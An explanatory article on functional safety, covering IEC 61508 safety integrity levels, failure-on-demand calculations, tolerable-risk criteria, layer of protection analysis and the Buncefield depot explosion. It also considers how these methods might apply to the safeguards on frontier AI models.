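# Safety integrity levels and layer of protection analysis as models for AI risk and control targets

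## Functional safety and the idea of matching a safeguard to a hazard

Functional safety is the part of safety engineering that deals with safeguards that detect a dangerous condition and respond before anyone is harmed. Engineers rely on it in chemical plants, railways, factories, hospitals and cars. Its general standard is IEC 61508, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Under the standard, engineers estimate how bad an accident would be and how often it would happen without the safeguard, then use those estimates to set how reliably the safeguard must work. Researchers have recently proposed similar reasoning for the risks of advanced AI models.

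### A tank and its trip

At a fuel depot, a pipeline fills a petrol tank while a gauge shows the level to control room staff, who stop the flow when the tank is nearly full. If they fail to, petrol overflows. To prevent this, the depot also fits a level switch above the normal fill line, which closes the inlet valve without anyone having to act. Engineers call this kind of automatic device a trip.

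Part 4 of IEC 61508 defines the terms for such cases, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of an international technical report, reprints the main definitions. *Harm* is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, here the stored petrol. A *hazardous event* is an event that may result in harm, here the overflow. The petrol may collect inside the retaining wall around the tank without hurting anybody, or its vapour may reach a spark. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its *severity*, or how bad the harm would be. For accidents at a plant, engineers usually express the probability as a *frequency*, the number of occurrences per year.

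The trip performs a *safety function*, an action meant to reach or keep a *safe state* when one particular hazardous event threatens. For the tank, the safe state is a closed inlet valve and a level that has stopped rising. Rausand points out in *Reliability of Safety Systems* that in some situations a safe state exists only as long as something keeps controlling the equipment. Switching off an aircraft in flight, for example, would not make it safe.

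Each time the trip has to act is called a *demand*. Demands on an overfill trip are rare, because the gauge and the staff deal with nearly every delivery. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009) warns that a trip so rarely used may lie dormant for years and develop a fault that nobody sees. British regulators, companies and trade unions wrote this guidance for fuel depots after a serious accident in 2005, and it was published by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

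The *residual risk* is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. Suppose filling runs past the limit once in ten years and the trip fails one in a hundred of those times. The tank then overflows about once in a thousand years. Whether that is good enough depends on the *tolerable risk*, the level people accept in the given context.

The 2005 accident happened at Buncefield, a depot in Hertfordshire, England, whose Tank 912 had both a gauge and an independent trip. The COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major industrial hazards, reconstructed the night in *Buncefield*. Petrol began flowing into the tank on the evening of 10 December. Just after three in the morning the gauge stuck, and because its three alarms depended on the same reading, none sounded. The independent level switch, set higher than the alarms, should then have closed the valves, but it failed too. Petrol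 began spilling from the roof vents at 5.37. More than 250,000 litres escaped, and the vapour exploded shortly after six. The accident injured over 40 people but killed nobody, and the fire burned for five days.

The switch was already inoperable when it was needed because its check lever had no padlock to hold it in the working position. The supplier had not told the installer that the lever needed one, and the installer's staff seem to have left the padlock off because they thought it was an anti-tamper device.

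### What counts as functional safety

IEC (2004), a basic guide to the standard, uses "functional safety" to mean the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to the signals it receives. The guide gives the example of an electric motor that might overheat. A thermal sensor that cuts the power in time is functional safety. Insulation that withstands the heat protects against the same hazard, but it isn't functional safety because it doesn't respond to a signal. Likewise, the tank's trip is functional safety, but the retaining wall around the tank is not.

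The international report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted gives the order of preference in IEC 61508: design the danger out, then add guards and protective devices, then inform the users. Functional safety, which includes trips, belongs to the second step. If a depot's operators can store less petrol, or store it further from neighbours, they should consider that before they debate the reliability of a level switch.

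### The requirement comes before the safeguard

The central idea is that the more severe the possible harm, and the more often people face the hazard, the more reliable the safeguard must be. Engineers work out the required reliability from the hazard before they design the safeguard. This order protects them from the temptation to build the device first and then accept whatever reliability it turns out to have.

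IEC illustrates the rule with a machine that has a rotating blade under a hinged cover. When operators lift the cover to clean the blade, an interlock cuts the power and applies a brake. A hazard analysis determines what the interlock must do, which is to stop the blade within one second once the cover has risen 5 mm. A separate risk assessment determines how reliable the interlock must be, based on how badly an accident could injure someone, from a bruised hand to a severed one, and how often operators lift the cover, from many times a day to less than once a month. The interlock must be far more reliable if operators could lose a hand and lift the cover daily than if they risk only a bruise and lift it monthly. In IEC's example, it must meet "SIL 2", the second of four safety integrity levels, which are bands of reliability each ten times stricter than the one below.

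The complete requirement therefore covers both the action and its reliability, and IEC requires engineers to determine both in full before design starts. Both apply to the whole chain of equipment, which for the blade means the switch on the cover, the circuit, the motor and the brake, because a perfect switch can't make up for a worn brake. HSE follows the same order for fuel tanks, where a depot determines the level of integrity it needs from a protective system before installing it.

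A requirement derived in this way can be no better than the estimate of harm behind it, and the Buncefield accident changed that estimate. Before the accident, as HSE recounts, an analyst would probably have expected an overflowing petrol tank to cause a flash fire or a burning pool, with one death on the site as the worst likely outcome. Nobody had recognised how much vapour a cascade of falling petrol gives off. Under the 2009 guidance, depots assume an explosion and count anyone within 250 metres of the tank wall as killed unless a specially protected building shelters them. The tanks and trips at other depots had not changed, but they now needed to be more reliable.

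### Why programmable electronics called for a standard

Safety functions once ran mainly on relays, switches and other hardwired devices. An engineer can define every way such a simple system fails. IEC gives the example of limit switches that cut the power to a motor. During the 1980s companies increasingly used programmable electronics, or computers, for these functions, because a computer could run sophisticated interlocks, check its own critical components far more often than a technician could, and save money over the life of the plant.

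The early results were poor. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Electrical, Electronic and Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Control Systems* (2011), written when IEC 61508 was still a draft, lists badly planned projects, inadequate safety requirements, weak procedures for validating software, and documents that did not match what was in the plant. An underlying technical difficulty was that a computer's failure modes are complex and not always predictable, even when its job is simple. Testing is necessary but cannot establish on its own that the safety function will work with the required certainty. According to the article, assigning a failure probability to a complex system containing software is also difficult and often impossible, so engineers had relied instead on rules for how people should design, build and maintain the software.

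The kind of failure that mattered had also changed. With hardwired safeguards, attention had gone to random hardware failures, in which parts wear out or break down by chance. Software does not wear out, and its faults are systematic failures, which have a fixed cause in design, specification or procedure and persist until somebody removes that cause. Systematic failures are not limited to software; the missing padlock at Buncefield was one too. The ILO Encyclopaedia cites an HSE analysis of 34 incidents involving control systems, in which 60% of the failures had been "built in" before the system entered use. The sample includes only cases that went wrong, so it gives no rate of failure, but it suggests that replacing worn parts on time would not have prevented most of these failures.

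Several countries responded separately. HSE's *Control systems* traces British guidance on programmable systems back to 1987, and by the early 1990s Germany had a draft standard and American engineering bodies had produced their own documents for the process industries. The IEC set out to write one standard that every sector could use. It published the first edition of part 1, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1998), in December 1998 and a second edition in 2010. Genorma's catalogue entry *IEC 61508-1 ED3* lists 13 November 2026 as the close of voting on a third edition of part 1, with the 2010 text still the published one.

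### What the standards cover

IEC 61508 has seven parts, which deal with topics including hardware, software, definitions and methods for choosing an integrity level. It is designed to be general, and IEC lists emergency shutdown in chemical plants, railway signalling, radiotherapy dose control and anti-lock brakes among the systems it applies to. The standard covers the chain from sensor to valve or brake, including any critical action by a human operator, and applies from first concept to decommissioning.

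Individual industries then write versions that suit their equipment. IEC 61511 is the version for the process industry, which includes oil, gas and chemicals. The consolidated text of its first part, IEC's *Functional safety* (2017), implements the 2010 edition of IEC 61508. British fuel depots follow IEC 61511. HSE sets SIL 1, the lowest of the four levels, as the minimum for overfill protection on large petrol tanks, and expects each depot to assess whether its tanks need a higher level.

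IEC 61508 does not cover the precautions needed to stop unauthorised people from damaging a safety system. It deals with accidental failures, such as stuck gauges, worn valves and misunderstood padlocks, rather than sabotage. The draft third edition, which the British standards body BSI released for comment as *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, goes slightly further. Its scope text requires engineers to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions when they analyse hazards, but it still excludes the precautions themselves and refers readers to separate cybersecurity standards.

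### Frontier AI and its safeguards

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Researchers worry, among other harms, that someone could use a model to help carry out a cyberattack or build a chemical or biological weapon. Developers therefore run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test how well a model performs the tasks that such a person would need done. In terms of the tank example, a model giving usable help with a weapon is a hazardous event, and a request for such help is a demand on the safeguards.

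Developers rely on several safeguards at once. Refusal training adjusts the model so that it declines harmful requests. Input and output filters block user messages and model responses that look dangerous. Account checks establish who the user is. Weight security aims to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers produced by training. A thief who has the weights can run the model without the filters and account checks, and can train the refusals away.

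The filters are often trained models themselves, and functional safety standards have only begun to deal with such components. The report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted classifies AI components by whether existing standards can govern their development. According to the report, deep learning models are likely to need at least some extra requirements, and for some AI components no known method, as of 2024, would reduce risk sufficiently. The BSI draft covers AI software that existing standards can govern, either alone or with supplementary requirements. It excludes other AI software but covers the hardware on which that software runs.

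*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) pairs a risk threshold, such as a score on a test of hacking skill, with a control threshold that safeguards must meet once a model reaches the risk threshold. The two are chosen together to keep risk below a stated tolerance. Under the framework, a developer would halt development if its safeguards fell short.

As with the tank, a measure of the danger determines in advance what is required of the safeguard. But the engineering method works with quantities that a depot can at least estimate. Records of past deliveries show how often filling goes wrong. Makers and users of level switches have seen many of them fail. Engineers can trace the wiring to find out whether two safeguards share a part, and a regulator has published figures for the risk it will tolerate. Developers of frontier AI may have none of these,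 so it is an open question which parts of the method still apply there.

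## Safety integrity levels: from tolerable frequency to required failure probability

Engineers determine which of the four safety integrity levels (SILs) a safety function must meet by calculating the highest *probability of failure on demand* (PFD) they can allow. The PFD is the average probability that the function fails when it has to act. To find the highest allowable PFD, engineers divide the highest yearly frequency of a given accident that a company or regulator will accept by the number of times a year the function will have to act.

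### Deriving the required PFD

How often the fuel tank overflows depends on how often filling runs past the limit and on the share of those times that the trip fails. In general terms:

frequency of the hazardous event = demand rate × PFD

Before anyone has chosen a trip, its PFD is the unknown. What engineers have instead is a limit on the left-hand side, the *tolerable frequency*, which is the highest yearly frequency of a given harm that a company or regulator accepts. Putting that limit into the equation and solving for the PFD gives:

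required PFD = tolerable frequency ÷ demand rate

Any trip with this PFD or a lower one keeps the accident within its tolerable frequency. Part 5 of IEC 61508, which gives example methods for choosing a level, describes the procedure. Engineers begin with the consequence, since a more severe accident calls for a lower tolerable frequency. They then estimate how often the hazardous event would happen with no safety function in place. For the tank, this is how often the gauge and the staff both fail to stop filling at the fill limit, and each such failure is a demand on the trip. The estimate can come from failure rates in comparable situations, from databases or from a predictive calculation. If the event is already rare enough, the tank needs no trip. Otherwise, the engineers divide the tolerable frequency by the estimated frequency and look up the level whose range contains the result.

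Suppose filling runs past the limit 0.2 times a year, and every overflow would kill one person. The company tolerates such an accident no more than once in 10,000 years, or 0.0001 times a year. The required PFD is 0.0001 ÷ 0.2 = 0.0005, which is in the band for SIL 3. The trip may therefore fail on no more than one demand in 2,000. Engineers also express this as a *risk reduction factor* of 2,000, which is one divided by the PFD. The calculation assumes that the trip provides all the risk reduction. If other safeguards could also stop the overflow, engineers can credit them and require less risk reduction from the trip.

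An error in the demand rate matters as much as an error in the tolerable frequency. If the engineers had assumed one demand in twenty years, they would have required a PFD of 0.002, which is only SIL 2. With a demand every five years, a trip with that PFD would let the tank overflow once in 2,500 years, four times as often as the company tolerates. IEC therefore limits how low a failure rate engineers may claim for the ordinary control system, here the gauge and its controls. Anyone who claims a lower rate must treat the control system as a safety system and meet all the requirements for one. In its 2003 guidelines for the process industry, IEC also advises plants to review the demand rate during operation, because a rate above the original assumption may mean that the SIL has to change.

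The multiplication also requires the safety function to be adequately independent of the control system whose failures create the demands, as IEC explains in *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, a text that the equipment maker Omron reproduces. If one fault can disable both the gauge and the trip, the trip is most likely to be out of order when the tank needs it, and overflows will be more frequent than the calculated product.

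### The four levels

IEC defines the bands in Part 1 of the standard, and the certification company Intertek (2026) reproduces them. The risk reduction factors in the table are calculated from the PFDs. Functions that face frequent demands have a separate measure, the PFH, which once stood for the probability of a dangerous failure per hour and which IEC now defines as the average frequency of such failures.

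| SIL | PFD (low-demand mode) | Risk reduction factor | PFH (high-demand or continuous mode), per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | over 10,000, up to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | over 1,000, up to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | over 100, up to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | over 10, up to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

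Each band spans a factor of ten, so the level alone can be too loose a requirement. A trip with a PFD of 0.0009 falls within SIL 3, but with 0.2 demands a year it would let the tank overflow about once in 5,600 years, nearly twice as often as the company tolerates. The engineers need to specify the PFD of 0.0005 as well as the level.

The bands stop at a PFD of 0.00001 and a PFH of 10⁻⁹ per hour, and engineers may not claim anything lower for a function that a single safety system carries out. According to the draft third edition of Part 5, these limits are what relatively complex systems, such as programmable electronics, can achieve at present, and a simple system may do better. If the company tolerated the overflow only once in a million years, the required PFD would be 0.000005, which is below the limit for a single safety system. The company would have to add a separate safeguard or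 make overfilling rarer in the first place.

### Rare and frequent demands

A function operates in *low-demand mode* if it faces no more than one demand a year. IEC's dictionary entry *mode of operation (SIL)* adds that demands must come no more than twice as often as the proof test, a periodic check for hidden faults. Above either limit, the function is in *high-demand* or *continuous mode*. *A semi-quantitative approach for verification of Safety Integrity Level requirements* (Abrahamsen and Røed, 2010) gives two examples. A safety valve down an oil well, which stays open until an emergency, is a low-demand application, and car brakes are a high-demand one.

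*Concepts and Requirements*, a set of course notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, distinguishes high-demand from continuous operation. A high-demand function operates only when something goes wrong, while a continuous one is part of the normal control of the equipment, so a dangerous failure leads almost immediately to the hazardous event. IEC 61508 puts both in the same column of the table.

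Frequent demands require a different measure because a broken safeguard usually stays broken until somebody discovers the fault. Suppose a safeguard breaks once in ten years on average, and technicians test it every year and repair it if necessary. A fault lasts about six months on average before a test reveals it, so the safeguard is broken about 5% of the time and its PFD is about 0.05. Multiplying the PFD by 0.2 demands a year gives 0.01 accidents a year, which is nearly right. Multiplying it by 100 demands a year gives five accidents a year, which is impossible if people repair the safeguard after an accident. When the safeguard breaks, the next demand comes a few days later, causes one accident and exposes the fault, so accidents can't be more frequent than breakdowns, which happen only once in ten years on average.

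The accident frequency is really the breakdown rate multiplied by the chance that a demand arrives before the next test. If λ is the yearly breakdown rate, d the yearly demand rate and τ the time between tests in years, and both breakdowns and demands come at random, then approximately:

accidents per year = λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−dτ)) ÷ (dτ)]

When demands are rare, the bracket is close to dτ/2. The PFD here is λτ/2, so the formula reduces to the demand rate multiplied by the PFD. When demands are frequent, the bracket approaches one and the formula reduces to the breakdown rate. The results for the safeguard in the example are as follows.

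| Demands per year | Demand rate × PFD | Accidents per year, with repair after an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.037 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.090 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.099 |

The two figures diverge gradually, so the line at one demand a year is a convention, but it is a sensible one because the two columns of the SIL table roughly agree there. A function with a PFD of 0.01 and one demand a year permits 0.01 accidents a year, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ an hour. The border between SIL 1 and SIL 2 is a PFD of 0.01 in one column and a PFH of 10⁻⁶ in the other.

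When demands are frequent, engineers don't need the demand rate and can convert the tolerable frequency from a yearly to an hourly rate and use it directly as the limit on the PFH. Suppose operators lift the cover of a machine with a rotating blade every day, and the company tolerates one severed hand in 1,000 years. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so the interlock on the cover may fail dangerously no more than 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, which falls in the SIL 2 range.

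Simple multiplication also assumes that a demand is instantaneous. NTNU gives the example of a fire pump that has a 2% chance of not starting and, once running, a 1% chance of failing in each hour. A fire breaks out once in 20 years and takes three hours to put out. The chance that the pump fails to start or stops before the fire is out is therefore about 5%, which means a fire without a working pump about once in 400 years. Counting only failures to start would give once in 1,000 years.

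The argument for using the PFH assumes that a safeguard stays broken once it fails and that an accident reveals the failure. Some safeguards for AI models fail differently. A filter may catch most harmful requests but miss a few because of their wording, even though nothing in it has broken. If nobody notices and corrects these misses, multiplying the number of demands by the PFD gives the expected number of failures, however frequent the demands are. For example, a filter with a PFD of 0.0005 that faced 10,000 harmful requests a year would let through about five.

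### Assigning a level without explicit numbers

Engineers often cannot quantify the demand rate, so Part 5 of IEC 61508 includes methods that use categories instead of numbers. Part 5 is informative, so companies may use other suitable methods (Lundteigen, 2026, *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*).

One of the methods, the *risk graph*, is a branching diagram. To follow it, the engineer imagines the equipment without its safety function and chooses a category for each of four factors. In IEC's example from the machinery industry, the consequence ranges from a minor injury, through one death and several deaths, to very many deaths. Exposure is either occasional or frequent, depending on how much time people spend in the danger zone. Avoidance is either possible under certain conditions or almost impossible, depending on how suddenly the event develops and whether people can escape. The probability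 that the unwanted event occurs is very slight, slight or relatively high. Each path ends in a level, a finding that no special safety function is necessary, or a finding that one electronic system is not enough.

The diagram does the same division in steps. A worse consequence raises the required SIL, as a lower tolerable frequency would. Greater exposure, less chance of escape and a more probable event also raise it, as a higher demand rate would. In the machinery example, one path leads to SIL 3 if the event is relatively probable, SIL 2 if its probability is slight, and SIL 1 if it is very slight.

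The designers of a risk graph still need numbers to define the categories and decide where each path ends. The draft third edition of Part 5 describes a cautious method, in which they set the category boundaries so that a situation at the worst boundary of every category still meets the risk criterion. Few real situations are that bad in every category, so most are assigned a stricter level than division would give. An engineer can therefore use a risk graph without seeing the tolerable frequency built into it.

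Engineers use the *hazardous event severity matrix* when they cannot quantify the risk, or at least its frequency. They rate the severity as minor, serious or extensive and the likelihood as low, medium or high, then count the independent safeguards, including the one whose SIL they want to find. The matrix assumes that each safeguard reduces the risk tenfold. IEC allows this assumption only if the safeguards are adequately independent and regularly tested. In IEC's example, a single SIL 3 system is not enough when the severity is extensive, the likelihood is high and there is only one safeguard.

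These methods are likely to stay the same in the third edition, because the only significant technical changes to Part 5 listed in Genorma's catalogue are updated references and alignment with the rest of the series. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the publication date for the new edition.

### Who decides what is tolerable

Engineers can estimate how often a tank with a given trip will overflow, but they cannot calculate whether once in 10,000 years is acceptable. Part 5 of the IEC standard treats tolerable risk as a matter for society that involves political factors, and proposes that regulators, the companies that create the risk and the people exposed to it agree on tolerable frequencies. The standard does not assign a SIL to any particular safety function.

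Britain's published criteria grew out of the public planning inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In the inquiry's report, Sir Frank Layfield recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk, because "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". HSE did so for nuclear power stations, and its 1992 document divides risks into three regions. A risk above an upper limit is unacceptable in ordinary circumstances, and one below a lower limit is broadly acceptable. Between the limits, people may tolerate a risk for the sake of some benefit, provided that those responsible keep it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

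HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) applies the same scheme to workplaces in general. It sets the upper limit at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public on whom others impose the risk. For both groups, a risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable. HSE also considers an accident that kills 50 people or more intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE's inspectors use the document to evaluate risks, and the consultants Burnup and Smith say that industry widely uses it to set the boundaries of the three regions.

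An individual limit applies to the total risk from the several hazards a worker faces, so it has to be divided before it can give a tolerable frequency for one hazard. The draft third edition of Part 5 suggests giving each safety function a share of the limit. Suppose a company aims to keep the risk of death for its most exposed worker to no more than 1 in 10,000 a year and allots a tenth of that to the tank. If every overflow would kill this worker, the tolerable frequency of overflow is 1 in 100,000 a year. With 0.2 demands a year, the required PFD falls to 0.00005, and the trip has to meet SIL 4 instead of SIL 3.

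Many companies record their criteria in a matrix of severity against frequency. In IEC's example, a "critical" accident, which could mean one death, is intolerable if it is "frequent" or "probable" and negligible only if it is "incredible". Each industry has to attach its own figures to these words. For example, "frequent" could mean more than ten times a year.

A British company whose risk is below the upper limit must still list what more it could do to reduce the risk, and do it unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, explains this test for sites with major accident hazards. It values preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 prices, and mentions a suggestion that costs of up to ten times the benefit could still be proportionate for risks near the upper limit. For example, a measure that removes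 a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of one death for 20 years has a benefit of about £33,000, and a company close to the limit might have to spend up to £330,000 on it. The PFD from the division is therefore the highest allowed, and the company may still have to install a better trip if it is cheap enough.

HSE expects companies to follow established good practice whatever their own risk estimates show. This protects workers from a company that uses those estimates to justify skipping an ordinary precaution. Lundteigen similarly calls functional safety as a whole risk-informed rather than purely risk-based, because regulations and industry practice count alongside the analysis.

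Other authorities and engineers set different limits. NTNU gives the example of 10 deaths per 100 million hours of exposure. For someone who works 2,000 hours a year, that is a risk of 1 in 5,000 a year, five times stricter than HSE's upper limit for workers. The Netherlands sets its criteria for the public by location, according to the consultancy Primatech's *Understanding risk tolerance criteria* (2012). The risk calculated is the greatest that a person could face at that location, whether or not anyone is present. Primatech considers some caution appropriate for the public because they have not chosen the risk.

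People also disagree over whether one accident that kills 100 people is worse than 100 accidents that kill one person each. Companies and regulators express their answer as a line on a graph of accident frequency against number of deaths. The more averse they are to large accidents, the more steeply the permitted frequency falls as the number of deaths rises. In its now-withdrawn guidance, HSE reported that research had questioned giving extra mathematical weight to large accidents. HSE preferred to compare the expected number of deaths, which counts 100 single deaths the same as one accident that kills 100.

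None of these choices depends on anything an engineer could measure on the tank or the trip. They also strongly affect the result, since a tolerable frequency ten times lower raises the requirement by one SIL.

### What a SIL describes

Suppliers often advertise a sensor or valve as "SIL 3", but a SIL applies to a complete safety function. *What Is Meant By A SILn System, Subsystem Or Component?*, another IEC text that Omron reproduces, explains that such a label correctly means the part can support functions up to SIL 3. The function as a whole may still fall short. For example, a trip may consist of a level switch, a controller and a valve, each with a PFD of 0.004, which is within the range of SIL 2. The trip fails if any one of them fails, so its PFD is about 0.012, which is only SIL 1. Bad installation can also stop good parts from working, as the missing padlock did at Buncefield.

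One safety system may also carry out several functions with different safety integrity levels. According to Rausand, the whole system must then meet the requirements of the highest level unless the functions are sufficiently independent within it.

A SIL is set as a requirement before a system achieves it. Lundteigen compares it to the snow load a roof must bear, which depends on where in Norway the house stands. The builder knows the load before choosing the beams, and the choice of beams does not change it.

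Abrahamsen and Røed describe a safety function that might not meet its required SIL even though its calculated PFD is low enough. The Norwegian oil industry's guideline requires SIL 3 for the function that shuts off a subsea well. The function's PFD, calculated from the PFDs of its logic, valves and relays, is 0.00022, well within the SIL 3 band. But in their example, the equipment is new, the crew has never carried out some of the operations, and the subcontractor has little experience in Norwegian waters, although the calculation assumes it has a lot. They argue that engineers could reasonably judge that the function does not meet SIL 3, and should then reduce either the PFD or the uncertainty before the operation begins.

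## Layer of protection analysis: how much each safeguard counts

Something other than the trip can usually prevent a filling error from causing a death. An operator may respond to an alarm in time, or nobody may be near the tank when it overflows. Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is used to decide how much each of these counts, and so how much risk reduction the trip still has to provide. The analyst multiplies the frequency of a cause by the probability that each safeguard against it fails, mostly in round factors of ten, and compares the result with the tolerable frequency.

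Several chemical companies developed LOPA separately in the 1990s. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, recall that some of these companies wanted a defence against early standards that would have imposed a minimum SIL for a given consequence, however many other safeguards a plant already had. The companies compared notes at a conference in 1997. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), this led to a textbook in 2001. Bridges and Dowell were its principal authors. They think engineers have probably carried out several million LOPAs since then.

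### From a cause to a required PFD

Each LOPA covers one cause and one consequence. A team has usually searched the plant for hazards beforehand and found a scenario that needs closer study. The analyst then collects four kinds of number:

- The *initiating frequency* is how often the cause occurs per year.
- An *enabling condition* is something that does not cause the accident but must hold for the cause to matter. For example, a faulty gauge can make a tank overflow only while someone is filling it.
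- Each *independent protection layer* is a safeguard that could stop the scenario alone, and it contributes its PFD.
- A *conditional modifier* is the probability that a release goes on to do harm, for instance that the vapour ignites, that someone is present, or that the person dies.

The calculation is then:

frequency of harm = initiating frequency × enabling conditions × PFDs of the protection layers × conditional modifiers

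Teaching slides from Purdue University present this as a simplified event tree. At each safeguard the scenario either stops or continues, and the accident happens only if every safeguard fails. The initiating frequency is measured per year, while the other factors are probabilities between zero and one. Bridges and colleagues report that analysts often forget to convert an enabling condition from a frequency to a probability, which gives a meaningless answer in "per year squared".

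If the result is below the tolerable frequency, the scenario needs no further safeguard to meet the target. If it is too high and a safer design cannot lower it enough, engineers add a safety function. Its required PFD is again the tolerable frequency divided by the frequency without the function.

### The tank and its alarm

Suppose the level loop on a petrol tank (the gauge, a controller and the inlet valve) fails 0.1 times a year. A high-level alarm has its own sensor, and an operator who hears it can stop the flow with a different valve. The alarm and the operator together fail one time in ten. Someone is near the tank 20% of the time, and to keep the example simple, every overflow ignites and kills anyone present. The company tolerates such a death 0.00001 times a year, or once in 100,000 years.

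| | Alarm has its own sensor | Alarm shares the loop's sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Failures of the level loop per year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| PFD of alarm and operator response | 0.1 | 1 |
| Probability that someone is present | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Fatal accidents per year without a trip | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Tolerable frequency per year | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Required PFD of the trip | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| Required level | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |

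In the right-hand column, the depot has wired the alarm to the loop's sensor. When that sensor sticks, the alarm stays silent, as all three alarms on the gauge did at Buncefield. The alarm therefore gets no credit, so the trip has to reduce the risk by another factor of ten. The depot could buy a SIL 3 trip, but it might do better to give the alarm a separate sensor.

Withholding all credit is slightly too strict, because the alarm would still sound if the loop failed due to a jammed controller or valve. But LOPA has no rule for partial independence. According to Bridges and colleagues, analysts who want to model shared parts have to use a more detailed method, either an event tree or a fault tree.

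The 0.2 probability that someone is present also needs checking. If the operator responds to the alarm by walking out to the tank, someone will be there when it overflows. The guidance that Bridges and colleagues use sets the probability to 1 in that case, and also when human error is the cause, because the person who made the error is often nearby. With a probability of 1, the left-hand column would give 0.01 fatal accidents a year, and the trip would need a PFD of 0.001, at the strict end of SIL 2.

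### What a safeguard needs to earn credit

IEC sets four tests for an independent protection layer in part 3 of IEC 61511:

- *Specificity*: its purpose is to prevent or limit one particular hazardous event.
- *Independence*: it does not rely on any other layer credited against the same event. It must also be independent of the cause.
- *Dependability*: engineers can count on it to work, because its design deals with both random and systematic failures.
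- *Auditability*: people can check regularly that it still works, for example with a proof test.

The 2003 edition also requires a safeguard to reduce risk at least a hundredfold to count as an independent protection layer. Control loops and alarms still get credit for a tenfold reduction in a separate column of its worksheet, and analysts now commonly call them independent protection layers too.

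The tests apply to a safeguard in a particular scenario, and Primatech points out that the same safeguard may qualify in one scenario and not in another. An alarm on the tank's gauge can't help when the gauge sticks, but it can when someone sends petrol to the wrong tank. A safeguard also has to act in time. IEC gives the example of a vessel that must not exceed a certain pressure, where a level sensor might not detect the problem until the pressure is already too high.

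Credit, like a SIL, applies to the whole chain of action. Chambers and Pearson (2011), in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls*, found that many fuel depots had claimed an "independent alarm" but described only the level detector and the alarm itself. The layer should also have included the operator's response and the means of stopping the flow. People also count as shared parts, so an analyst may credit a work group, such as one shift of operators, only once in a scenario, according to Bridges and colleagues.

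The typical values below come from tables in the IEC standard. AIChE's 2001 textbook lists the same values for the control loop and the relief valve.

| Safeguard | Typical PFD | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary control loop | 0.1 | It is not part of the cause |
| Operator response to an alarm | 0.1 | The alarm is separate from the cause, and someone is there to respond |
| Relief valve | 0.01 | Sound design, inspection and maintenance |
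| Trained person, no stress | 0.01 to 0.0001 | |
| Person under stress | 0.5 to 1 | |
| Vessel strong enough for the highest possible pressure | 0.0001 or lower | Corrosion is understood and inspections are on schedule |

IEC limits what companies may claim for an ordinary control system, even one with an excellent record. *IS/IEC 61511-1* (2003), India's adoption of the 2003 IEC text, states that when the control system is the cause, the analyst may not assume fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour (0.0876 a year, or about one every eleven years). When the control system is a safeguard, the analyst may assume it reduces the risk no more than tenfold. IEC chose 10⁻⁵ because any lower rate falls within the SIL bands. In IEC's worked example, the staff of a chemical plant had never seen a failure that disabled their temperature control loop, but the team still gave it a PFD of 0.1.

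Splitting the control system into parts does not avoid the limit. Chambers and Pearson give the example of a loop whose sensor fails 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour, its controller 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ times and its valve 5 × 10⁻⁶ times. Each rate on its own is lower than the limit allows, but the loop fails if any part does, so its failure rate is exactly the limit of 10⁻⁵ an hour.

### Adding up the causes

A tank can overflow for several reasons, and people nearby face the total risk from all of them. Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, analyses a petrol tank that ships fill about 50 times a year. Chambers, who works for HSE, chose figures typical of the many LOPA studies he had reviewed over 20 years, though HSE does not endorse them for use elsewhere.

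The tank has three safeguards, each with a PFD of 0.1: an alarm on the gauge, a level check by a second operator, and an independent automatic trip that does not meet IEC 61511. Someone opens the valves to the wrong tank once in 200 deliveries, which makes 0.25 times a year. If the petrol overflows, an explosion like Buncefield's also requires calm weather, with a probability of 0.03, and ignition, with a probability of 0.8. The expected number of explosions from this error is therefore:

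0.25 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.03 × 0.8 = 0.000006 a year

Chambers gives the alarm no credit when the gauge is stuck. He also includes an enabling condition of 0.137, because the tank is filling for only 1,200 of the 8,760 hours in a year. He allows this factor only if the gauge is known to be working when each delivery begins. It doesn't apply to human errors, since their frequency is already based on the number of deliveries.

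The explosion could kill people outside the site, so the tolerable frequency is once in ten million years. The last column shows the PFD that an additional safety function would need.

| Cause | Explosions per million years | Required PFD |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge sticks or reads low | 3.3 | 0.030 |
| Valves opened to the wrong tank | 6.0 | 0.017 |
| Free space in the tank miscalculated | 6.0 | 0.017 |
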